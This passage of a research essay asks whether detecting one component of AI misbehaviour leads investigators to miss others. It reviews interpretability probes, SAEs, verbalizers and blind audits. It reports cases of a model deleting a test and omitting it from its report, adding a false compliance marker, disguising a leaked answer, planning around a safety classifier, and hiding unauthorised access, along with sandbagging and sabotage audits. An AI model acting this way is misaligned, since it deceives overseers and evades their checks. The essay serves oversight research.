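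The evidence on whether correct marks change how people search is also mixed. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues found changes in eye movements only when the software was wrong. Gommers and colleagues found that people using software that was nearly always right looked longer at lesions and covered less of the breast. Both findings could be correct, because Taib's team measured the pace of eye movements and Gommers's team measured where people looked.

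Cancer was also far more common in all of the mammogram experiments than in a screening clinic, with a rate of about 40% or more. Wolfe, in an editorial that Hall (2025) describes in *Mammography Study*, puts the rate of disease in North American screening at about 0.4% and points out that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Radiologists at work have less reason to expect a first cancer, let alone a second, and may be more willing to trust an unmarked area.

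A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show images with two lesions to some readers unmarked and to others with one lesion correctly marked, then count how often each group finds the other lesion. They could do the same with records of AI agents' work by planting an altered test and a false report, then flagging only the report for some readers. A third group could list everything that looked suspicious before seeing the flag, which would help show whether the order matters.

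## What does an interpretability flag reveal about the rest of an act?

When medical software draws a box on an image, the doctor can still see everything outside the box. Tools that read a language model's activations show less, because each reading covers one token, and an agent's run can contain thousands of tokens that the tool never read or read without flagging. What a flag implies about the rest of an act therefore depends on how the tool works and on what it means when other tokens aren't flagged.

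### How a tool reads one token

A linear probe takes the activation at one layer of the model, a list of numbers h, and computes a score, w·h + b. It multiplies each number by a learned weight from the list w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. A high score means the activation resembles those from the deceptive training examples. Natarajan and colleagues trained such probes on factual statements but left out the last five tokens of each. For instance, the training data included "The blue whale is the" but not the word that would make the sentence true or false. This pushes the probe to learn the effect of an instruction to deceive, rather than whether the sentence is false.

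A low score means only that the activation doesn't resemble the deceptive examples. The agent may be honest at that token, or it may be deceiving in a way the examples didn't cover.

An SAE feature is computed in nearly the same way. In the simplest design its value is max(0, w·h + b), so it is zero unless the activation points far enough in the feature's direction. But if the SAE never learned a direction for a concept, it can't flag that concept, however strongly the model represents it.

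Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer of Claude Mythos Preview, about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers chose features that matched a list of worrying concepts, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and checked a sample of training transcripts for them. Another model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers discarded groups in which a feature had fired for a harmless reason, such as the model reading a story about a liar. A transcript may therefore have gone unflagged because nobody sampled it or because its problem wasn't on the list.

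The verbalizer is the most elaborate of the three tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works:

1. Researchers make two copies of the model they want to study.
2. They insert a single activation into the first copy's prompt, in place of a word, and this copy (the verbalizer) writes a short description of it.
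3. The second copy turns the description back into an activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals, so the descriptions leave something out. The descriptions also contain false details. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often right than those that appeared once.

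The verbalizer's description of a single token takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Investigators have to choose which tokens to check, and a token often has no flag because nobody ran the verbalizer on it.

In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a verbalizer to read 50 random tokens from each response and see whether a model suspected that it was being tested. On a blackmail scenario, the readings showed this suspicion less often than the model's writing did. Sampling explains part of the gap. If the suspicion occupies 50 tokens of a 3,000-token response, 50 random readings will miss it about 43% of the time. If it runs through a tenth of the response, they will miss it less than 1% of the time. But sampling can't explain the whole gap, because the verbalizer didn't mention the suspicion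 even at tokens right next to where the model had written it down.

A random reading is therefore much more likely to catch a lasting state than a one-line act. In the payment program, an agent's worry about failing the task might show up throughout the run, while the edit to the test might take only a few dozen tokens.

### How one verdict loses the location

Software usually combines a response's token scores into one number, by averaging them or taking the highest. In the hypothetical responses below, ordinary tokens score 0.1, and each false passage contains ten tokens that score 0.9.

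| Response | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, one false passage | 0.26 | 0.9 |
| 500 tokens, one false passage | 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 500 tokens, three false passages | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| 500 tokens, none | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Averaging dilutes a short lie in a long response. A threshold of 0.2 would catch the single false passage in the short response but miss all three in the long one. The maximum catches every response that contains a lie but doesn't show whether there is one or several, and neither number shows where the false passages are.

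The maximum also causes more false alarms as responses get longer, because a single token above the threshold is enough to raise one. If each token in an innocent response had a one in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold, 18% of innocent 200-token responses would raise an alarm, as would 86% of innocent 2,000-token responses. Developers can raise the threshold to compensate, but they will then miss weaker traces of deception.

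Some probes learn how much weight to give each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows these weights for one response. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so if one passage gets most of the weight, every other passage has less influence on the verdict.

Combining tokens makes probes more reliable. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes for a model's uncertainty rather than deception, and found that averaging over the response held up better on unfamiliar data than using only the last token. Developers also have little reason to care where in a response a probe fires if they judge probes by AUROC. When Natarajan and colleagues compared 2,000 probes, the choice of tokens explained 0.6% of the variation in performance, while the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6%.

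An investigator can find which part of a response raised the flag if the software keeps the score for each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* prints a response with each token coloured by its score, so a reader can see which words look deceptive. An investigator who has only a verdict should ask for the token scores.

### Four acts by Claude Mythos Preview

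Anthropic describes several acts in enough detail to compare what the model did with what the tools flagged. It ran these analyses on early versions of the model, so the results may not represent the version it released to partners.

| Act | Component | What the tools flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | A search that exposed the answer by accident | No concerning SAE features |
| | Using the answer without disclosing the leak | SAE features for cheating and privileged information; verbalizer text about being unable to unsee the answer |
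| | Adjusting the result to look less suspicious | SAE features for avoiding suspicion and for manipulation; similar verbalizer text |
| Deleted test | Deleting a test file | SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules; verbalizer text about a grader |
| | Leaving the deletion out of the report | None mentioned |
| False compliance marker | Using a forbidden method | Verbalizer text about a possible loophole |
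| | Adding a label that denied using it | Verbalizer text about misleading a checker |
| Blocked permission | Trying to add a disallowed setting | SAE feature for policy violation |
| | Planning a workaround after the block | SAE features for evasion and secrecy; verbalizer text that treated the workaround as legitimate |

In the leaked-answer case, the model was instructed not to read certain database records that held the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer but widened the margin of error around it, reasoning in writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version of the model.

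The tools flagged the cheating and the cover-up but not the search. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the search was an accident. That seems reasonable, but the strength of this evidence depends on how often concerning features fire when a model snoops deliberately. Suppose the search had an even chance of being deliberate, and that these features fire on 80% of deliberate searches and 5% of innocent ones. The missing flag would then lower the chance that the search was deliberate from 50% to 17%. If the features fire on only 30% of deliberate searches, the chance would fall only to 42%.

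Someone who investigated only the flagged part of the run could easily get the cause wrong and conclude that the model had gone looking for the answer. When the model reasoned that it had seen the answer unintentionally, features related to rationalising theft fired. Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model regarded its own excuse as somewhat disingenuous. But the model probably did come across the answer by accident while searching, and it seems to have used that accident to justify what it did next.

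In the deleted-test case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that the five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion.

SAE features suggested that the model represented the deletion as breaking a rule, but none suggested that it was thinking about a grader. The verbalizer's descriptions, however, mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens and included a worry about losing marks for deleting tests. Anthropic is inclined to believe the verbalizer because the theme recurred so often, and suspects that its SAE was too small to have learned a feature for graders. If so, an investigator relying on the SAE alone would have found the act but missed a possible motive.

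The model's motive is still uncertain. The task's instructions mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the verbalizer may have been describing something the model had read rather than something that drove its decision. Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts of a grader affected what the model did.

The missing disclosure is the hardest part of this act for these tools to flag, because an omission has no token of its own. Everything the report said was true, but a reviewer could find the omission by comparing the report with the list of changed files. Restoring the deleted test would then show that the repair had broken something.

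Training a probe to detect omissions is also harder. Zhang and colleagues had so few real examples of concealment and evasive wording that they added invented dialogues to their training data. They ran the finished transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. Such a probe can detect signs of deception in the text, but it does not measure what the original agent computed when it left something out.

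In the false-marker case, the model's instructions ruled out macros (small programs that automate steps), Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway and put a line at the top of its script stating that it had used none. The program never used that line. The verbalizer described the line as a "compliance marker" and as a trick to mislead automated checks, although the model wrote nothing about being graded.

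As with the false report in the payment program, a reviewer who deleted the false line would leave the other component, the macros, in place. But this flag is more useful to the reviewer than a probe score would be, because its description mentions compliance, which could lead the reviewer to ask which rule the model was pretending to follow.

In the blocked-permission case, a safety classifier (software that blocks dangerous actions) stopped the model from writing a disallowed setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was right, then planned a workaround, which the classifier also blocked. The model then wrote a clean script. While the model planned the workaround, features for evasion and secrecy fired, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate.

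Anthropic thinks both readings could be correct, because the features may activate when the model gets around a check, whether or not the model thinks this is wrong. The verbalizer could also have invented the justification, or picked up an excuse the model was constructing for itself. The flags are therefore better evidence of what the model did than of why it did it. An investigator with only the SAE readings might have reported deliberate deception, and one with only the verbalizer's output might have reported a misunderstanding.

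None of these cases gives a figure for component recall. Anthropic's researchers could already see what the model had done when they chose which tokens to show the verbalizer, so they knew where to look. They also chose striking examples to write up. To measure component recall, they would need to list the components of many acts in advance and count how many the tools flagged.

### What a high detection rate counts

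The best-known result for deception probes comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that the 2025 probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary, unrelated chat.

That rate counts whole responses, so, like the run-level scores described earlier, it doesn't measure how many components the probe found. An altered file doesn't count unless the researchers treated the edit as a response. Suppose a probe catches 96% of false closing reports but is never run on the agent's edits. In runs like the payment program, where the report is one of three components, its average component recall would be 32%.

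The 96% also depends on how the researchers combined tokens to set the threshold. Their released code pooled individual tokens from all the ordinary chats, but the method required averages over whole responses. When Cooney and colleagues used those averages, the probe caught only 73.2% of role-play lies. Pooling gives long chats more influence than short ones, which may be why the original threshold was too low.

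Cooney and colleagues also tested whether detectors that work on models told to lie still work on models trained to lie. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed it knew the truth. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

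The standard probe's median score was 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on trained ones. A probe that read the model's answer to the question "did you lie?" scored 0.81 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the lie.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the standard probe still did no better than guessing, so it apparently couldn't detect that kind of secret. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, so training the model to lie seems to have caused its drop.

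The standard probe's scores were also more informative than its balanced accuracy suggests. Its AUROC on trained lies was 0.75, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary chat was in the wrong place. An investigator might therefore learn more by comparing the probe's scores on an agent's suspicious and routine answers than by waiting for a score to cross that threshold.

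Newer probes do much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. They then tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside an ordinary one. On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

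These probes also give more information about where the misbehaviour occurred. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". In one example, the score crossed the threshold at the first step of the hidden task.

This is useful for finding where an act begins, but less useful for separating its parts. The researchers counted every step after the hidden task began as bad, even if the agent did ordinary work in that step. That labelling makes sense for a question about the whole run so far. But if an agent altered a test at step 5, rewrote the history at step 9 and lied in its report at step 12, a probe that flagged every step from 5 onwards would get a perfect score without distinguishing the rewrite and the lie from the work in between.

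Hollinsworth and colleagues also designed their probes to detect only statements that the model believes are false. This excludes misleading but true statements, so the report in the deleted-test case might not count as a lie. The questions about unrequested actions might detect the deletion itself, but nobody tested the probes on that case.

A probe can also miss a goal if investigators question the model only in a setting where it doesn't pursue that goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers, but not free users, towards a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not have "believed" it had the goal when talking to free users.

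Another of their models deliberately did badly at maths, and the probe was poor at telling its false denials from honest ones (AUROC 0.63). When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This suggests that finding one component can make another easier to detect, if investigators show the model what they have found before questioning it. However, the result comes from only one model, and the researchers argue that it may not have known about its goal until it saw the example.

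Better training data may not produce one probe that catches every kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe scored 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and the best of their specialised probes scored 0.657. But probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. The activations usually contained enough information for a probe to detect the deception if the researchers already had examples of that kind to train it on.

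Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) searched models' activations for a direction that separated deceptive arguments from honest ones, removed it and repeated the search. *Caught in the Act* reports from 20 such directions in one small model to nearly 100 in two larger ones. Many of these directions may be partial copies of the same signal, so finding nearly 100 doesn't mean that there are that many kinds of deception. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a probe that fires on a false report would also fire on a doctored history.

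### Leads that the outputs don't contain

Despite these gaps, the tools can reveal things that nobody could learn from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that each denied having a particular hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor could not tell the lie from the truth by reading them. The probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

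Probes aren't always better than simpler methods that use only the model's outputs. Across eight models with hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues' most complex probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. A method that compared how likely each model was to admit or deny that it had answered untruthfully scored 0.913.

The tools can also cast doubt on an innocent explanation. In another of Anthropic's cases, an early version of Mythos Preview gained access it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the traces. It left a comment saying that this would keep later comparisons of the files tidy, which is plausible enough that a reviewer who read only the comment might have accepted it. But features for manipulation fired during the clean-up, which the verbalizer described as a way "to avoid detection".

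An alarming flag can also lead investigators to a fault in the setup rather than a bad motive. In one training exercise, a model had to delete some files but emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame fired. The model emptied the files because a bug in the exercise had left it without a tool for deleting them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a verbalizer to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied in it, and before any obvious clue in the user's message. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Verbalizers have also helped investigators in blind audits.

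A finding is more credible when two tools agree on it. Anthropic used a probe and a verbalizer to look for a model's unspoken suspicion that a conversation was a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer overall, so Anthropic had more confidence in the transcripts that both clearly flagged.

How much this helps depends on whether the tools make the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain a problem, and each tool is five times as likely to flag a transcript with a problem as one without. One flag raises the chance of a problem from 5% to 21%. A second, independent flag raises it to 57%, but a second flag that only repeats the first leaves it at 21%. A probe and a verbalizer read the same model's activations, so the true figure is probably in between. Their agreement is also evidence only about the component that both flagged.

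Investigators can correct one method's explanation of an act by using another method that works differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as the result and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the answer, which suggested that it had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. The researchers then traced the SAE features that contributed to the answer and found that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and had relied more on that than on the tool's result.

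## How much of a planted fault do AI audits recover?

A *blind audit* is a test in which investigators examine a model or codebase without knowing what fault, if any, somebody planted in it. The organisers know what was planted, so they can count what the investigators miss, which nobody could do for the acts of Claude Mythos Preview described above. Most blind audits test only whether investigators find a single planted fault, so they do not measure component recall.

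### One hidden behaviour per model

Marks and colleagues ran a game in 2025 in which teams examined a model trained to exploit flaws in its own scoring and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Taylor and Bloom, who helped run a later game, point out that the earlier game included no harmless models. It therefore couldn't show how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one.

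Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the test many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

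The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAE features gave little benefit overall. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. It averaged 51.3% across tools for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest.

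One of the tools contained useful evidence but made the investigator slightly worse on average. This tool supplied summaries of 50 suspicious conversations that an automated tester called Petri had already held with the target. With the summaries, the investigator recognised models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but recognised models that secretly put animal welfare first in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. So machine-generated leads can narrow an AI investigator's search, as they can a person's.

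In other runs the investigator had the evidence and didn't recognise it. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what tools surface and what the investigator recognises may narrow as agents improve. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so the gap may already have narrowed.

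### Does fixing one task fix the others?

A model is *sandbagging* if it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. It can do this on one task or on many, so an investigator who catches it on one still has to find out which others, if any, are affected.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute with five models, two of which sandbagged. One, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and the other, Oak, only on a set of hacking exercises. Some of the models also had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes, then another 80 in which they could also train the models.

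In the first phase, they classified only Oak correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed".

In the second phase, the team trained models on a single correct example from a test and checked whether the models' scores jumped. Cedar's did, and the team raised its estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

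For Cedar, training on one task mostly removed the underperformance on others. After training on a single science question, it scored 17 points higher on the hacking exercises and 41 points higher at noughts and crosses. Oak, however, underperformed just as much on the hacking exercises after training on reasoning and programming examples. Taylor and Bloom conclude that training a model on a task it was sandbagging often improved its performance on other sandbagged tasks, while training on tasks it wasn't sandbagging generally didn't.

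An improvement that carries over to another task doesn't prove sandbagging either, because a harmless comparison model gained 10 points on a reasoning test after training on a programming example.

The team's handling of Oak shows how investigators can drop a correct flag. After the first phase, the team correctly suspected that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking exercises, and put the chance at 75%. They then trained it on other tasks, saw no effect on its hacking, lowered the estimate to 45% and classified Oak as harmless. They had run out of time to train it on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. The researchers think this result would have persuaded the team.

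Even that check would have overstated how much Oak was underperforming. Oak stopped underperforming when its instructions came in a particular format, and its score then rose by only 13 points, so the rest of the 35-point gain was presumably ordinary learning. One team looked at five models, which is enough to show how an audit might fail but too few to show how often audits do.

### Suspecting a codebase and locating the fault

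The Auditing Sabotage Bench (Gan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auditors could detect sabotage in research code and say what to fix. It used nine machine-learning codebases, each with an honest version and at least one sabotaged version that changed the main finding. Auditors knew there was a 50% chance of sabotage. They estimated the probability that the codebase was sabotaged and proposed up to five ranked fixes. The human auditors had two hours, help from AI models and an AI-written audit to start from.

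| Auditor | AUROC for sabotage | Right fix named first | Right fix among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI help | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

The table's scores for suspecting sabotage and locating it can't be compared directly, because guessing earns an AUROC of 0.5 but almost never names the right fix. Measured against guessing, Gemini did about equally well at both. Its AUROC of 0.77 and its 53% rate of naming the right fix are each a little over halfway from guessing to perfect. By the same measure, people were worse at suspecting sabotage than at locating it, as long as they had five attempts.

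A reviewer of the payment program might distrust the whole run because its code comments are sloppy. The reviewer would be right that something was wrong, but still wouldn't know that one of the tests was false. AUROC gives full credit for a correct suspicion even when it rests entirely on an irrelevant detail.

Such mistakes are likely because real research code contains bugs and questionable choices that have nothing to do with sabotage. These made auditors suspicious of honest codebases and took up places on the list of five fixes that the fix for the real fault might have filled. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors all leaned towards suspicion, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended to put the chance of sabotage below 50% even when its own list contained the correct fix.

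In 11% of sabotaged cases for Gemini and 16% for people, the list of suggestions included the right fix but not at the top. A developer who tried only the first suggestion would have missed between a fifth and a third of the correct diagnoses.

Gan and colleagues think omissions are the hardest faults to locate. An omission leaves nothing odd to notice, as with Claude Mythos Preview's unreported deletion, so an auditor has to know that the missing step belongs there. This is plausible, but nine codebases are too few to measure how much harder omissions are to locate.

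### How correct flags disappeared from a summary

An audit can also lose a finding after making it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a shortened version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but didn't train them to hide it. They also included two models without sabotage training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and one experienced auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

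The auditor got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the others. The automated agent alone, judged by its written report and its average scores, exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent had seen the evidence for the other two models. It almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in its notes and scores for individual conversations, and in some of those conversations the model said outright that it meant to do harm. But the overall report didn't mention sabotage by either model, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the two models without sabotage training.

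Averaging over conversations dilutes rare events just as averaging over tokens does. If 10 of 2,000 conversations score 10 out of 10 for misbehaviour and the rest average 3, the overall average rises only to 3.035. The background here was also unusually noisy because all five models behaved erratically in ways unrelated to sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded by itself if the comparison model had been the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

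The auditor found the missing evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. High scores for "bizarre" behaviour were particularly useful. This remedy takes little effort, but it works only if the scores for individual conversations are good, as they were here.

The auditor also handled a false lead sensibly. One of the models without sabotage training had written a clearly misleading report while acting as a monitor. The auditor treated this as a reason to look for more cases, found no other clear one, and kept the estimate below 50%.

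An audit can reach the correct verdict on a model without finding everything the model does. When one saboteur model was given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed" to continue, it wrote that it planned to insert security holes. The auditor never found this, but the miss did not affect the verdict. Nobody counted how many of each saboteur's bad behaviours the audit found.

### Several faults in one project

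*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of any study to measuring component recall. One researcher carried out 10 AI safety experiments honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions, which contained 33 separate faults in total. The researchers classed 17 of these faults as major, meaning the main conclusion would stay badly distorted unless someone corrected them.

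The 25 human auditors examined one project at a time, for 104 audits in total. They had the final report, the code and a log of the work. They could use AI assistants, run their own experiments at no cost and read two audits by Claude Opus 4.8. After 30, 60 and 90 minutes, they estimated the chance of sabotage and wrote down five guesses at its cause.

The auditors could barely tell sabotaged projects from honest ones. Their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than guessing. On average, they fully identified 17% of the faults and partly identified another 9%.

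Auditors at least partly identified one or more faults in 33 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects. In 22 of those 33, they missed at least one major fault. In the other 11, they covered every major fault, but some projects had only one major fault.

One project, which tested whether a model could predict how training would change another model's behaviour, had six faults, three of them major. Within 30 minutes, all five auditors had identified one major fault, a learning rate set too low. They had another hour, but by the end none had identified the other two major faults or two of the minor ones, and one auditor had partly identified the third minor fault.

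That looks very much like satisfaction of search. The five auditors had 25 chances to identify a remaining fault and partly identified one. In the other projects, auditors at least partly identified 35 of 125, or 28%.

But the remaining faults may have been harder to find. One of the two major faults was also missed by every AI auditor in the study, though the other could be found, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both fully identified it. The comparison also rests on one project that stands out because of this pattern, and five people missing the same fault is weaker evidence than five people missing different ones. To test whether the learning-rate fault distracted these people, the researchers would have needed a version of the project without it.

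A second possible cause is a test the saboteur ran late in the project, which clearly showed the problem with the learning rate. Shenoy and colleagues say this test pointed the AI audits, and later the human auditors, to the fault. So the human auditors may have started with a correct machine flag and other faults nearby, a situation none of the medical studies isolated. But every human auditor received AI audits, so nobody knows what the auditors would have found without them.

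The answer form may have held them back as well. It had room for five guesses, and this project had six faults.

### More time, and findings that vanish

Auditors had to work for the full 90 minutes, so they couldn't stop after their first find. The extra time helped less than one might hope. The table tracks the same 155 chances to identify a fault.

| Working time | Fully identified | Partly identified | Missed |
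|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22 | 11 | 122 |
| 60 minutes | 27 | 8 | 120 |
| 90 minutes | 27 | 14 | 114 |

When auditors had three times as long, the number of faults they at least partly identified rose from 33 to 41. In their final reports, they identified 19 faults that they had missed at 30 minutes, but missed 11 of the 33 they had identified earlier.

Shenoy and colleagues say auditors may have changed their minds or the grading may have varied. The limit of five guesses is another likely reason, because adding a new guess meant dropping an old one. Someone who read only the final reports would not know that an auditor had once had the right answer.

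Different auditors found different faults. Combining three people's 30-minute reports recovered 39% of the major faults, counting partial identifications as half, compared with 25% for one person's 90-minute report. This comparison overstates the benefit of combining reports, because it counts every correct guess and ignores the wrong ones, which a real investigator couldn't tell apart. Wrong or unmatched guesses outnumbered correct ones by 195 to 64, and auditors were only slightly more confident in the correct ones (a median of 30% against 20%). Some of the unmatched guesses may have been real flaws that nobody planted.

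The best AI auditors probably did better than people, even though the models couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the faults and GPT-6 Astra 26%. But when the researchers pooled all the reports from people and models, 13 of the 33 faults still weren't fully identified.

These audits also show that how strongly auditors suspect sabotage doesn't always match whether they identified the fault. In one project, an auditor fully identified the fault and still put the chance of sabotage below 50%, which is reasonable because honest researchers make mistakes too. In the projects that the saboteur had expected to be hardest to audit, no person or model identified any fault, yet people rated these projects as more suspicious than honest ones (AUROC 0.75). That figure comes from only two distinct attacks, so it could be due to chance.

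The audits give little support to the idea that omissions are especially hard to identify. Two of the sabotaged projects failed mainly because they left out a method that would have worked. Two of the seven auditors who saw these projects fully identified the omission, a slightly higher rate than the average for all faults.

### Language models looking for every bug

Most evidence about finding several faults comes from ordinary software, where nobody is trying to deceive the searcher. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 software projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then asked coding agents to find the bugs in the original code.

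When an agent audited a whole project at once, it reported a few problems and stopped, finding less than 1% of the bugs. Paina and colleagues then split each project into small groups of files and gave each group to a separate session, which raised recall about tenfold. The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, found 20.8% of the bugs.

The gain suggests that the agents had been stopping far too early, because the same kind of model could find many more bugs when it had less to cover. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest setting also increased recall from 5.3% to 17.3%, while the cost rose from $8 to $131.

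A panel of AI judges checked a sample of the reports that matched none of the 2,457 bugs and confirmed 84% of them as real, so low recall here doesn't mean that the agents found little of value. The agents mostly found different bugs from the ones maintainers chose to fix, with more arithmetic errors and fewer missing cases. Someone who judged the agents by the number of real bugs they reported would think they had been thorough.

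In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents looked for a bug by using a program as a customer would. They reached the feature that contained the bug in 75.4% of runs and identified the faulty behaviour in 50.0%. In about half of the runs where they didn't identify it, they never reached the feature, and in the rest they reached it but didn't recognise the fault. In one run, Grok 4.6 fixed the handling of phone numbers, addresses and notifications on an account page, but never tried the photo upload on the same page, where the bug was. A single run isn't enough to tell whether the other repairs caused it to miss the bug.

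Agents also lose findings between the search and the report, as Anthropic's auditing agent did. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes two ways this happened when agents searched the Linux kernel for flaws. Some agents dropped a suspected flaw before answering the question that would have settled whether it was real. Others had good evidence for a flaw but left it out of the final report or garbled it.

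Agents that look for the cause of a bug may settle on one when there are several. *AgentSZZ* (2026) presents an agent that traces a bug to the earlier code changes that introduced it, and the agent tends to name a single change. Its recall was 23.0% better than an older method's on Linux bugs, which average 1.04 such changes each, but only 3.9% better on bugs from the Apache projects, which average 1.46. *AgentSZZ* attributes the smaller improvement to the agent's tendency to name one change, though the two sets of bugs may differ in other ways.

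A second agent recovers some of what the first misses, but less than one would expect if their misses were unrelated. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), the four best agents each found about 75% of the security flaws that a code change had introduced. If their misses were unrelated, three such agents should together have found about 98%, but they found about 90%. Even combined, all eight agents in the test missed 23 flaws. Repeated scans by one model can also miss the same kinds of flaw. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, the best model repeatedly missed the same two kinds in the largest project.

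### Does the first find make a model miss the next?

No published test of AI auditors or language models isolates the effect of finding one fault on the chance of finding another. That would require planting the same fault alone in some cases and beside an easier one in others. Shenoy and colleagues planted several faults together but never planted any of them alone. Each AuditBench model has only one planted behaviour.

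Pushkar and colleagues came closest, by varying the number of flaws they planted in a file. But each model gave all its answers in a single list, so the results can't show what happened after it found the first flaw. The models made almost no false reports in C files even when they missed most of the flaws, so wrong answers weren't taking the place of right ones. The models could have listed more flaws but didn't, rather like the radiologists who became reluctant to report.

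In Python files, however, four of the five models found about the same share of the flaws, or a larger one, when there were nine as when there was one. The fifth model, Mistral, has identical figures for Python and C, probably because of a copying error. The Python results therefore suggest that finding one flaw doesn't reliably make a model stop looking for the rest.

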